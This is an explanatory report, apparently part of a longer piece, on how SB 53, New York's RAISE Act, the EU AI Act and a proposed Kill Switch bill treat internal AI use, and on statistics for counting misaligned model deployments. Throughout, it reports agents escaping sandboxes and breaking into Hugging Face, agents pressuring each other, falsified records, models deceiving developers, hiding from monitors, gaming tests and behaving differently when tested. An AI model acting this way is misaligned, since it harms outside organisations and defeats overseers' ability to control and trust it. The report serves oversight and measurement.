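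California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) passed in September 2025 and has applied since January 2026. The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A model trained with fewer operations is outside the law however capable it is, although the state encourages developers to report incidents involving such models. Most of the duties discussed here fall on "large frontier developers", whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million.

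SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count. This definition is almost identical to the release-only count. By the time it deploys a new model, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk. For Heron, the invented model from the first section, the report would be due on 29 June, when partners get access, seven weeks after staff do.

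The definition of catastrophic risk is much wider. It covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, if there is a foreseeable and material risk that this will contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. SB 53 therefore has separate duties that don't depend on release:

- A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it reviews risk before it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The framework must also cover the risk that a model in internal use gets round oversight.
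- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.
- Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

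The public cannot obtain the internal-use summaries or the incident reports through California's public records law. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, amendments removed internal-use assessments from public disclosure and limited some types of incident to those that cause actual harm.

Three of the four types of critical safety incident now require such harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it is excluded, but deception in other evaluations or in training runs can count. The incident rule therefore covers nearly as many stages as the whole-lifecycle count, but its severity threshold excludes almost everything that happened in 2026.

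The bill for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the state legislature first considered in 2025 defined "deploy" as using a frontier model or making it foreseeably available to others. That definition would have come close to counting internal use as deployment. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced it with California's definition, word for word. The governor signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

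The amended act also copies California's internal-use summaries and its four types of incident, but is stricter in several ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or having enough facts to reasonably believe it did. The regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, must agree to any reporting schedule other than every three months. Large developers must also register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

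### The European Union

The EU AI Act has two terms for what others call deployment. "Placing on the market" means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time. "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for its first use, which includes the provider's own use. Staff use inside the EU seems to fit the second term easily.

The act treats an AI system and the general-purpose model inside it separately, and the duties for models depend on the model being placed on the market. Kwon and Casper point to recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that precede the act's articles, as a way to apply those duties to internal use. If a provider builds its model into a system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Staff usually need a model that is connected to tools and company computers, so most internal use would qualify.

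Under the same recital, though, the duties should not apply to a provider's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and if nobody's rights are affected. A company could argue that its research agents fall under this exception. A regulator could reply that their work is essential to providing the company's future products. Until this question is settled, an analyst can't assume that the duties cover internal use.

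The act also excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system reaches the market or enters service. Companies can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the act. Yet for the most powerful models, signatories agree to assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle" and to report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. They have to give regulators a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. Kwon and Casper note that for a purely internal model, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

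### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) doesn't define deployment. It would apply to companies that operate AI systems built with more than $100 million of computing power, offer the technology to third parties, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. It would therefore not cover a company that kept all its models internal. If a company sells some models and keeps others internal, the bill probably covers the internal ones too, but the wording is ambiguous.

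These companies would have to be able to shut their systems down, and they would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security. The threshold for reporting is far lower than California's. A company could have to report an AI system that hides its actions from a monitor or interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction, even if nobody was hurt. The department could then order the company to restrict the system or shut it down.

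But an incident counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill's sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, cited the Hugging Face intrusion when they introduced it on 23 July. Tom's Hardware pointed out that an identical event would not appear to trigger the bill's emergency powers, because the agents were taking a test. The mismatch arose because the draft is dated 13 July (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026), three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

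The sponsors could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't attach that condition to "other structured testing". Some exclusion is sensible, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and there is no need for a federal report each time they succeed. An exclusion limited to events whose effects stay inside the test would avoid these reports without exempting a real break-in. It would also better suit the sponsors' stated purpose, since a summary from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes incident reports as a way to learn from failures.

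| Rule | Equivalent of deployment | Internal use | Training and evaluation | Deadline for incidents | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Access for a third party | Separate duties | Covered, except evaluations designed to elicit deception | 15 days | Yes |
| RAISE Act | Access for a third party | Separate duties | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Placing on the market, or putting into service | Probably covered in many cases | Covered by the Code for models within the act's scope | 2 to 15 days | Yes; the European Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026 |
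| AI Kill Switch Act | None | Probably covered if the company also sells access | Structured tests excluded | 15 days | No |

### Enforcement so far

California has a working portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The summaries are confidential. Cal OES does not have to produce its first anonymised report on incidents until 2027, so there is no official incident total yet.

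The Hugging Face intrusion was the first serious test of SB 53. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the intrusion.

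In July, two lawyers had already checked the intrusion by OpenAI's agents against the definition. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) quickly ruled out the three types of incident that require actual harm. On the fourth, they thought the agents might have used deception and that the test was not designed to elicit it. They most doubted that the intrusion demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, because it caused limited financial damage and no injuries.

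Wijk and colleagues later found falsified records, which strengthen the case for deception somewhat but do not settle the question of catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a company has to resolve these questions before it knows whether to report, even though the report is meant to answer them.

Other allegations concern models that OpenAI did release. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. In September, the group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026). Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review, but California does not appear to have announced any.

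California may soon change SB 53. OpenAI asked the state to strengthen it in August, after an incident that the law did not cover (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. Unless the state lowers the threshold, its first incident report could list no incidents for a year in which agents from several companies broke into other organisations' systems.

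### Company policies

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so a company's promise to check a model before internal use can become enforceable, but the company decides how much to promise. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

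Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, once a model reaches a set level of ability at AI research, the company reviews the argument for its safety before deploying it internally at large scale. A small group of researchers could presumably use the same model without this review.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two main capability levels. A model with "high" capability in a dangerous area needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with "critical" capability also needs them during development. The framework also covers important agents that only staff use, if they substantially advance what AI can do. For example, in August OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, a pause that Fortune (2026) tied to a critical threshold. That summer OpenAI also introduced a separate alignment check, which can keep a model from staff for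 behaving badly even if its capabilities are unremarkable.

Anthropic relies more on periodic reports. Since February 2026, it has committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to assess risk across the company every three to six months. It usually relies on checks made during training, but it made an exception for Mythos Preview, which it held for 24 hours because of signs of the model's capability.

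All three companies therefore usually decided whether to check a model based on its capabilities. This makes sense for preventing catastrophes, since a weak model can do little damage, but it works poorly for counting misaligned models. The model that posted on GitHub against its instructions had passed whatever checks OpenAI had in place before internal use. Of the checks described here, OpenAI's new alignment evaluation is most likely to change how many misaligned models reach staff.

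### One event under each rule

Suppose a company with offices in California, New York and the EU earns $2 billion a year, mostly from selling access to its AI models. It also has a large research model called Wren, which only its staff use. On 1 February 2027, during a test of its hacking skills, Wren escapes its sandbox and alters 300 customer records at a Dutch delivery firm. Nobody is hurt, repairs cost $40,000, and Wren does not try to deceive the company. The company discovers the event on 10 February. Assume the company has signed the EU's Code of Practice and Congress has passed the Kill Switch bill as drafted.

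| Duty | Deadline if it applies | Does the event trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public transparency report, California and New York | At release | No, because no third party can use Wren |
| Incident report, California | 25 February | No, because there was no injury, deception or damage on the required scale |
| Incident report, New York | 13 February at the latest | No, for the same reasons |
| Summary of internal-use risk, California and New York | Next scheduled summary | Only indirectly, if the company's risk assessment takes the event into account |
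| Serious incident report, EU | 15 February, if it counts as a serious cybersecurity breach | Possibly, if Wren falls within the act's scope |
| Incident report, Kill Switch bill | 25 February | No, because it happened in a structured test |

The event might never appear in any public record. Ordinary hacking and data protection laws may still apply, but an analyst would not learn from them that an AI model was responsible.

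If Wren had edited its logs to hide the change from the company's monitors, the event would come closer to California's fourth type of incident, though the company would still have to decide whether the event demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. If Wren had altered the records during ordinary staff work, with the same damage to the delivery firm, the Kill Switch bill would probably require a report, because its definition of losing control includes a system that pursues a goal its developer did not intend.

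### A risk report for internal use

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has proposed one standard report that would satisfy SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice. A developer would write one whenever it deployed a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue in it that the model was safe to deploy. The developer would assess means, motive and opportunity for both misbehaviour by the model and misuse by insiders. METR used the same headings in its *Frontier Risk Report*.

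The main improvement would be earlier reporting. Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos Preview's alignment risk only after staff had used the model for six weeks. If a report had been required at internal deployment, the company would have had to explain its reasoning when that use began. A company might not know enough by then to write a good report, but the report would at least show what the company did not know.

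These reports would also give analysts a dated record of when important models reached staff, which no current rule provides. The record would be incomplete, because developers would decide which models were "substantially" riskier and models below that bar would not appear. Outsiders could use the record only if a regulator published the dates, or at least the number of reports.

### Gaps in the rules

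Kwon and Casper compared these laws in January 2026 and found three gaps that would let internal use escape oversight. One is unclear scope, since neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act explains when internal use becomes "extensive". Forty engineers' use of Heron might count as extensive because their agents work all day on the company's code, or it might not because the engineers are a small part of the workforce.

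Internal models also keep changing between assessments. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then adjusts it daily throughout February, adding new tools and connections. By March the system may be able to do far more, yet the company could judge each change too small to report. The EU's Code handles this better by requiring a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, for instance because it has more tools. However, the provider still decides which changes are material.

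The third gap is that California and New York ask for summaries instead of the underlying test results and have no independent way to check those summaries, even though supporters call the policy "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, accepts that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

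Regulators may not know which developers and internal models to examine. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would let the government request code, training data and model weights. But officials would first need to know that a company had a model covered by the bill, and they would see no sign of a model used only inside the company. New York's register will solve only part of this problem, since it will identify the developers but not their internal models.

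### Cost, secrecy and security

Closing these gaps would have drawbacks. A rule that covers every experiment could create too much paperwork for researchers, and one that exempts research could exempt nearly everything, because a model that helps build its successor is doing both research and useful work. Kwon and Casper suggest looking at what a model does, such as whether it does work the company relies on or has access to sensitive systems, but regulators would have trouble verifying that. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to check, but it might cover a harmless model in heavy use and miss a dangerous one in light use.

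Arnold and Llerena think much of the burden is avoidable. Most incidents do not need an urgent report, so a company could send a short notice while it deals with the problem and a full account later. Regular reports would also remove the rush to finish an assessment before a release. They warn against requiring companies to report their assessments' findings without setting a minimum standard for the assessments, because a company could then avoid trouble by looking less carefully. SB 53 is open to this objection because a developer summarises "any assessment" of internal risk and largely designs the assessment itself.

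Companies also have real secrets to protect, including how they train and test their models. Kwon and Casper reply that banks, drug companies and nuclear operators already give regulators confidential information. But Arnold and Llerena argue that a report is of little use if it stays confidential in a state agency that lacks the expertise or authority to act on it, and they credit outside experts with much of the early understanding of the Hugging Face intrusion. Publishing counts and dates while keeping technical details confidential would address most of these concerns and be enough for a frequency estimate.

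The security argument is harder to answer, because a file describing a company's strongest unreleased model and the weaknesses in its monitoring would be valuable to a thief or a foreign government. California requires OES to limit access to people with a specific need to know, which reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. But the models themselves are a more attractive target than any report about them, and Kwon and Casper point out that competition gives companies a reason to put off expensive protections. If regulators never see how an internal model is guarded, they can't tell whether a company has put off those protections.

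## How the choice of count changes the estimated frequency

In most of the cases from 2025 and 2026, the model misbehaved during training, during evaluation or while working for the developer's staff. The table sorts the cases by stage and shows which counts include them.

| Case | Stage of the events | Release-only count | Internal-use count | Whole-lifecycle count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME's cryptocurrency mining, 2025 | Training | No | No | Yes |
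| Early versions of Mythos Preview, February–April 2026 | Mostly staff use | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's note-passing agents, May 2026 | Training | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's long-running model, disclosed July 2026 | Staff use and evaluation | No | Yes, except events in evaluation | Yes |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Evaluation | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's four intrusions, January–July 2026 | Evaluation | No | No | Yes |
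| Haiku 4.5's false tip to police, July 2026 | Evaluation or staff use | No | Possibly | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved September 2026 | Alignment tests, perhaps staff use | No | Only if staff worked with it | Yes, if it could act on real systems |
| OpenAI's escaped research model, 20 September 2026 | Training | No | No | Yes |

The release-only column is empty because the table sorts events rather than models. Outsiders have used ROME, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so an analyst who considers the released versions misaligned could include as many as seven models in a release-only count.

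A wider survey of events shows a similar gap between the two counts. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* examined 22 incidents in which AI agents went, or tried to go, beyond what their operators had approved. Only one happened in deployment, when an agent deleted a production database. Twelve happened in evaluations and six in internal tests. In the other three, agents under training or evaluation reached public services. Two of the internal tests kept every effect inside a sandbox by design, so excluding them gives 20 events for a whole-lifecycle count and one for a release-only count. The gap is partly due to the survey's rules, which admitted an incident only if a developer, an evaluator or a public body had reported it first-hand, and so would exclude most customers' stories about misbehaving agents.

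### Events divided by exposure

A rate is the number of events divided by the exposure, the amount of use in which those events could have happened:

rate = events ÷ exposure

Suppose a company's staff use 20 models and start 4 million agent runs in one year. Two of the models turn out to be misaligned, and agents seriously misbehave in 80 of the runs. That is one misaligned deployment for every ten models, and serious misbehavior in 2 of every 100,000 runs. If the company doubles its models and runs the next year, and the models are no better or worse, the yearly numbers of misaligned deployments and serious incidents double, but the rates per model and per run stay the same.

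Runs also differ in length. In the survey's mathematical model, each attempt within a run can end it in one of three ways: the agent finishes the job properly, stops safely, or gets out of bounds. If the chances of these endings at each attempt are s, g and e, the chance that the agent gets out of bounds within K attempts is:

(e ÷ h) × (1 − (1 − h)^K), where h = s + g + e

If e and s are both 1 per cent and there is no safe stopping, the chance of getting out over ten attempts is 9.2 per cent. If both are 10 per cent, it rises to 44.6 per cent. On an impossible task, where s is zero, an agent that never gives up and has unlimited attempts will eventually get out, however small e is. If the agent is nine times as likely to give up as to get out, it will get out in only one run in ten.

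A rate per run from short customer conversations therefore says little about staff agents that work for days.

### What a larger sample is worth

The figures in this example are invented. Over two years, a company's staff use 40 models, and the company releases eight of them. Auditors judge two of the 40 misaligned, and neither was released.

| | Release-only count | Internal-use count |
|---|---|---|
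| Misaligned models | 0 of 8 | 2 of 40 |
| Observed share | 0% | 5% |
| 95% range for the share | Up to about 31% | About 0.6% to 17% |
| Observed frequency | 0 a year | 1 a year |
| 95% range for the frequency | Up to about 1.5 a year | About 0.1 to 3.6 a year |

The 31 per cent is the largest share that eight good models leave reasonably plausible. If 31 per cent of the company's models were misaligned, eight in a row would still all be fine about 5 per cent of the time. (The ranges for the internal-use count allow a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end. The frequency ranges assume that misaligned models turn up independently at a steady average rate.)

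An estimate of exactly zero is plainly too confident after eight models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, avoid such zeros with a standard adjustment that adds half an event and one trial:

adjusted rate = (events + ½) ÷ (trials + 1)

This gives 5.6 per cent for the released models and 6.1 per cent for the internal ones, so the two counts lead to almost the same estimate even though they seemed to disagree.

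The zero also does not show that the company's checks worked, because if the company had chosen its eight releases at random, it would have released neither misaligned model 64 per cent of the time.

The larger sample gives a better estimate if the 40 models resemble the ones whose rate the analyst wants to know, but a misleading one if many of them were unusual. Delaney and colleagues suggest that an internal system deserves a risk report if it is more capable than anything the developer has released, has fewer safety features, or comes from a new kind of training that makes misalignment harder to rule out. An analyst could divide the sample by the same criteria. Suppose ten of the 40 models were experimental in one of these ways, and both misaligned models were among them. The rate is then 20 per cent for experimental models and zero for the other 30, so the overall 5 per cent describes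 neither group. The internal data are still useful, because finding no misaligned models among the 30 ordinary ones puts the upper limit on their rate at about 10 per cent, far below the limit of 31 per cent from the releases alone.

### Screening before release

A company that tests its models before release should release a smaller share of misaligned models than its staff use. Let m be the share of internally used models that are misaligned, and d the share of those that the company's checks stop. Then:

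misaligned share of released models = m(1 − d) ÷ (1 − md)

Suppose m is 5 per cent and d is 80 per cent. Of 1,000 models, 50 are misaligned, and the checks stop 40 of them. The company releases the other 10 along with 950 good models, so the misaligned share is 10 in 960, or about 1 per cent. The formula assumes the checks never stop a good model. If they also stopped a tenth of the good ones, the share would be about 1.2 per cent.

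An analyst who sees only releases cannot tell from that 1 per cent how many internal models are misaligned. It could be that 2 per cent are misaligned and the checks stop half of them, or that 17 per cent are misaligned and the checks stop 95 per cent. Customers face the same risk in both cases, but staff in the second case work with about eight times as many misaligned models.

Screening also changes the mix of misaligned models that remain. Suppose 45 of the 50 misaligned models are careless and five are deceptive, and the checks stop 40 careless models and no deceptive ones. The checks still stop 80 per cent overall, but deceptive models make up a tenth of the misaligned models that staff use and half of those that customers get. A misaligned release could therefore be more dangerous, on average, than a misaligned internal model, even though it is rarer.

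### Rare events and many runs

If each run has the same small chance p of a serious event, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one event in N runs is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

At a rate of 2 events per 100,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has a 2 per cent chance of producing at least one event. The chance rises to 18 per cent with 10,000 runs and 86 per cent with 100,000. A company whose staff start 5,000 runs a day would reach 100,000 in 20 days, less than half the time that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before its announcement.

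The amount of use affects counts of models as well as counts of events. If an analyst calls a model misaligned after one serious act, a heavily used model is more likely to be labelled misaligned than a rarely used model that is equally prone to such acts. A clean record is also weak evidence of a low rate unless it covers many runs. After N runs without an event, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is about 3 ÷ N, so even 100,000 clean runs cannot rule out a rate of 2 per 100,000.

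### Correcting a raw rate

The 86 per cent applies only if the runs are independent. If they are not, *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* puts the chance of at least one event between the chance for a single run and N times that chance, up to a maximum of 100 per cent. Here the range is 0.002 to 100 per cent. At the lower limit, a common cause makes either every run fail or none. The average number of events is two per 100,000 runs in every case, but they may come in rare, large clusters.

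The Hugging Face intrusion was one such cluster. According to OpenAI, when one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline.

Models can be related too. Suppose the 40 internal models belong to ten families of four, and the correlation between models in the same family is 0.5. A standard survey formula gives the number of independent models that would be equally informative:

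40 ÷ (1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5) = 16

The margin of error is then about 1.6 times as wide as it first appeared.

To correct for missed events, the analyst divides the number found by the share of events that the monitors catch, if that share is known. Two events found suggest 2.5 in all if the monitors catch 80 per cent, and ten if they catch 20 per cent. The analyst has to remove false alarms before dividing, because a monitor that wrongly flags one run in 10,000 would produce about ten false alarms in 100,000 runs, compared with two real events.

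A monitor that stops a run when it detects something prevents some events, so a lower count reflects a real decrease. If the monitor only observes and agents learn to hide from it, the recorded rate falls while the true rate stays the same. An analyst needs to know which type of monitor was in use before treating a falling rate as an improvement.

Stress tests produce high rates because testers choose situations that provoke bad behaviour. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, the analyst multiplies the test rate by the share of real tasks that resemble the test, then adds the rate from all other tasks. ImpossibleBench, one of the benchmarks in the survey, sets programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. On one set, GPT-5 cheated 54 per cent of the time. If one real task in 1,000 had such a contradiction and the model never cheated otherwise,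 the rate in use would be 54 per 100,000 tasks. When GPT-5 could flag a task for a human, it cheated 9 per cent of the time, which would reduce the rate in use to 9 per 100,000.

The last correction is for configuration. The chance that an attempt takes an agent out of bounds is the product of two others:

chance of getting out = chance of trying × chance that a try succeeds

In one study that the survey cites, agents tried something forbidden in 82 per cent of runs and succeeded in 41 per cent. In another, they tried in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three. The second group looks much safer by successes alone (12 per cent against 41), but its agents tried more often and their surroundings stopped most of them. Counting attempts does not fully remove the effect of the surroundings, since agents choose what to try partly according to what their surroundings allow. Still, the comparison shows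 why a rate from a badly sealed test should not be used unadjusted in an estimate for released models, or the other way round. If a better sandbox cuts the success rate of attempts from 50 to 0.5 per cent, the rate of escapes falls 100-fold even if the model tries just as often.

### Forecasting rates with Deployment Simulation

In June 2026, OpenAI published a way to estimate some of these rates before anyone uses a model. The method, Deployment Simulation, works as follows:

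1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model and remove identifying details.
2. They delete the existing model's last reply, and the new model writes its own.
3. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders count the known kinds.
4. The share of bad replies becomes the forecast.
5. If the company releases the model, the same graders read real conversations to check the forecast.

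In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues forecast how often four models in the GPT-5 series would misbehave. They used about 1.3 million conversations and covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from lying about tools to producing forbidden sexual content. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, for example, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7.

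The simulation had mixed results against simpler methods. Among the kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's existing tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. It did better than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories where behaviour changed a lot.

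The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, which engineers may be able to reduce. With a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

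The simulated conversations were also realistic. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to pick out tests, it labelled as tests 5.1 per cent of simulated conversations, 5.4 per cent of real ones and almost 100 per cent of traditional evaluations. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would therefore be more likely to misbehave in the simulated conversations than in traditional evaluations.

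The most relevant experiment for the internal-use count used about 120,000 coding-agent runs by OpenAI staff. The agents originally used GPT-5.4, and the researchers replayed the runs with GPT-5.5 to forecast how it would behave inside the company. Letting an untested model act on live systems could have caused the harm they were trying to predict, so another AI model simulated the systems' responses. At first, a model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6 per cent of the time. That rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would produce, once the simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code, past responses and read-only network services.

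The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Replaying GPT-5.4's own runs gave rates close to its real ones, which is good evidence that the simulator is accurate but does not test the forecast for GPT-5.5. Still, a company could use this method to estimate a model's rate of misalignment in internal use before giving staff access, while the model's internal-use count is still zero.

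OpenAI does not expect the method to measure events that happen less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of one million conversations.

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that even billions of samples might contain no example of a catastrophic action. The centre hopes to estimate the probability of such actions from a model's internal structure instead. If a catastrophic action required 20 internal features to be active at once, and each was active 1 per cent of the time, its probability could be estimated at 0.01 to the power of 20 without anyone having seen it happen. That calculation treats the features as independent, so the estimate could be too low if a shared cause activates several of them together. The centre reported that it had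 not yet beaten existing methods that oversample dangerous inputs and correct for it afterwards.

### From misaligned deployments to catastrophes

Like core damage, a misaligned deployment only stands in for the catastrophe itself. To get from one to the other, the analyst takes each stage of a model's life, multiplies the frequency of an event by the chance that it leads to catastrophe, then adds up the stages:

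catastrophe frequency = sum over stages of (event frequency × chance of catastrophe per event)

An earlier invented example had two misaligned models a year reaching staff and one of them reaching customers, with a 1 in 400 chance of serious harm during staff use and 1 in 100 after release. Take that harm to be a catastrophe, and suppose that five misaligned models a year, including those two, can act on real systems during training and evaluation, where the chance is 1 in 5,000. (These chances are large to keep the arithmetic simple.) The total is:

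5 × 1/5,000 + 2 × 1/400 + 1 × 1/100 = 0.001 + 0.005 + 0.010 = 0.016 a year

The next table shows the same history under each count. The chance of catastrophe now covers everything that happens to a model once the count includes it.

| Count | Misaligned deployments a year | Average chance of catastrophe per deployment | Catastrophes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release-only | 1 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Internal-use | 2 | 0.75% | 0.015 |
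| Whole-lifecycle | 5 | 0.32% | 0.016 |

The frequency of misaligned deployment rises fivefold from the first row to the last, but the frequency of catastrophe rises by only 60 per cent. The catastrophe total is lower in the first row because that estimate counts only releases and has no separate term for harm that can happen before release. Moving staff use from "deployments" to "pre-release incidents" would not change the total, because its contribution would still be 0.005.

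Taking the frequency from one row and the chance from another would be a serious mistake. Five deployments a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, would give 0.05 catastrophes a year, about three times the correct total. The mistake could easily happen if one team counted misaligned models over the whole lifecycle and another estimated the danger of a misaligned release.

Wisakanto and colleagues advise working in orders of magnitude, and at that level of precision the choice of count would hardly matter in this example. It matters more for a company with excellent checks before release. Suppose ten misaligned models a year reach such a company's staff, but the company releases only one every ten years. With the same chances of catastrophe, release contributes 0.1 × 1/100, or 0.001 a year, and staff use contributes 10 × 1/400, or 0.025. A release-only estimate would miss about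 96 per cent of the risk from the two stages.

The chance of catastrophe per event is the weakest number in these estimates. Two proposals would help compare models, but neither supplies a probability. One, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), multiplies a model's training compute by scores for its autonomy and its reach, meaning the share of systems and users it could affect if misaligned. A capable model in a sandbox would otherwise score almost zero, so the proposal sets a minimum for reach and recalculates the score whenever reach changes. The minimum is sensible because OpenAI's agents quickly got from a sandbox to another company's servers.

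*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies scores for misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring. Across 13 models, the combined score had a correlation of 0.84 with how often a model completed a harmful objective without the monitor noticing in 400 simulated cases. The correlation was 0.57 across individual models and scenarios. The score is useful for ranking models, but a score of 0.2 does not mean a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. An analyst still has to estimate that chance, and a tenfold error in the estimate would be much larger than the difference between 0.010 and 0.016.

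### Counting one model twice

Many models pass through several stages, so adding the counts can include the same model more than once. In the example, two misaligned models reached staff, and one of them also reached customers. Adding the internal-use and release-only counts would give three misaligned models instead of two.

The same error can enter the risk calculation. There are two sound ways to combine staff use and release:

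- Count each model once, when staff first use it, and let the chance of catastrophe cover the rest of its life. This gives 2 × 0.0075 = 0.015 a year.
- Count the model again at each stage it reaches, and let each chance cover only harm that begins at that stage. This gives 2 × 0.0025 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.015 a year.

Mixing the two methods gives 2 × 0.0075 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.025 a year, which is two-thirds too high because the 0.0075 already includes the chance that the company releases the model and the release ends in catastrophe.

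The second method needs a rule for delayed harm. If a model plants a weakness in its successor's code during staff use, and the damage occurs after the successor's release, the harm counts toward staff use because it began then. The successor adds a second event only if it is itself misaligned. Even then, its chance of catastrophe should exclude damage from the planted weakness, because the first model's figure already includes it.

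### What developers would need to publish

Outsiders can do some of this work with public data. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold with OpenAI's private data. That is accurate enough to detect large problems in a chatbot, but WildChat contains nothing like the long agent runs that staff start inside a company. OpenAI acknowledges in a blog post that the most informative evidence often depends on data that only developers have.

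To calculate the rates in this section, an analyst would need the following from each developer:

- **Models and dates.** A list of every model, including unreleased ones, with its family and the dates on which each stage began and ended.
- **Exposure.** The number of runs at each stage and in each configuration, with their typical length.
- **Screening.** The number of models that each check stopped, and the reason.
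- **Monitoring.** The share of runs that the company reviewed, and the share of deliberately planted events that its monitors caught.
- **Events.** For each one, the dates on which it happened and on which the company found it, its severity, whether it occurred in a stress test, and whether the attempt succeeded or something blocked it.
- **Circumstances.** Whether the agent could have finished the task within the rules, whether it had a way to stop, whether it tried to, and how many other agents it was in contact with.

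Published reports often omit the circumstances of an incident. Of the 22 incidents in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, nine had reports that left it unclear whether the task was possible within the rules. Only one report revealed whether the agent had a way to stop, and that was because the abort command had failed. None of the 102 benchmark evaluations in the survey released everything needed to estimate how the chance of escape builds up over repeated attempts.

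Nearly everything on the list is a number, a date or a yes-or-no answer, so a company could publish most of it without revealing how it trains its models. The list of models and dates would be the easiest part to produce. That part and a judgement on which models were misaligned would be enough to calculate all three yearly counts.
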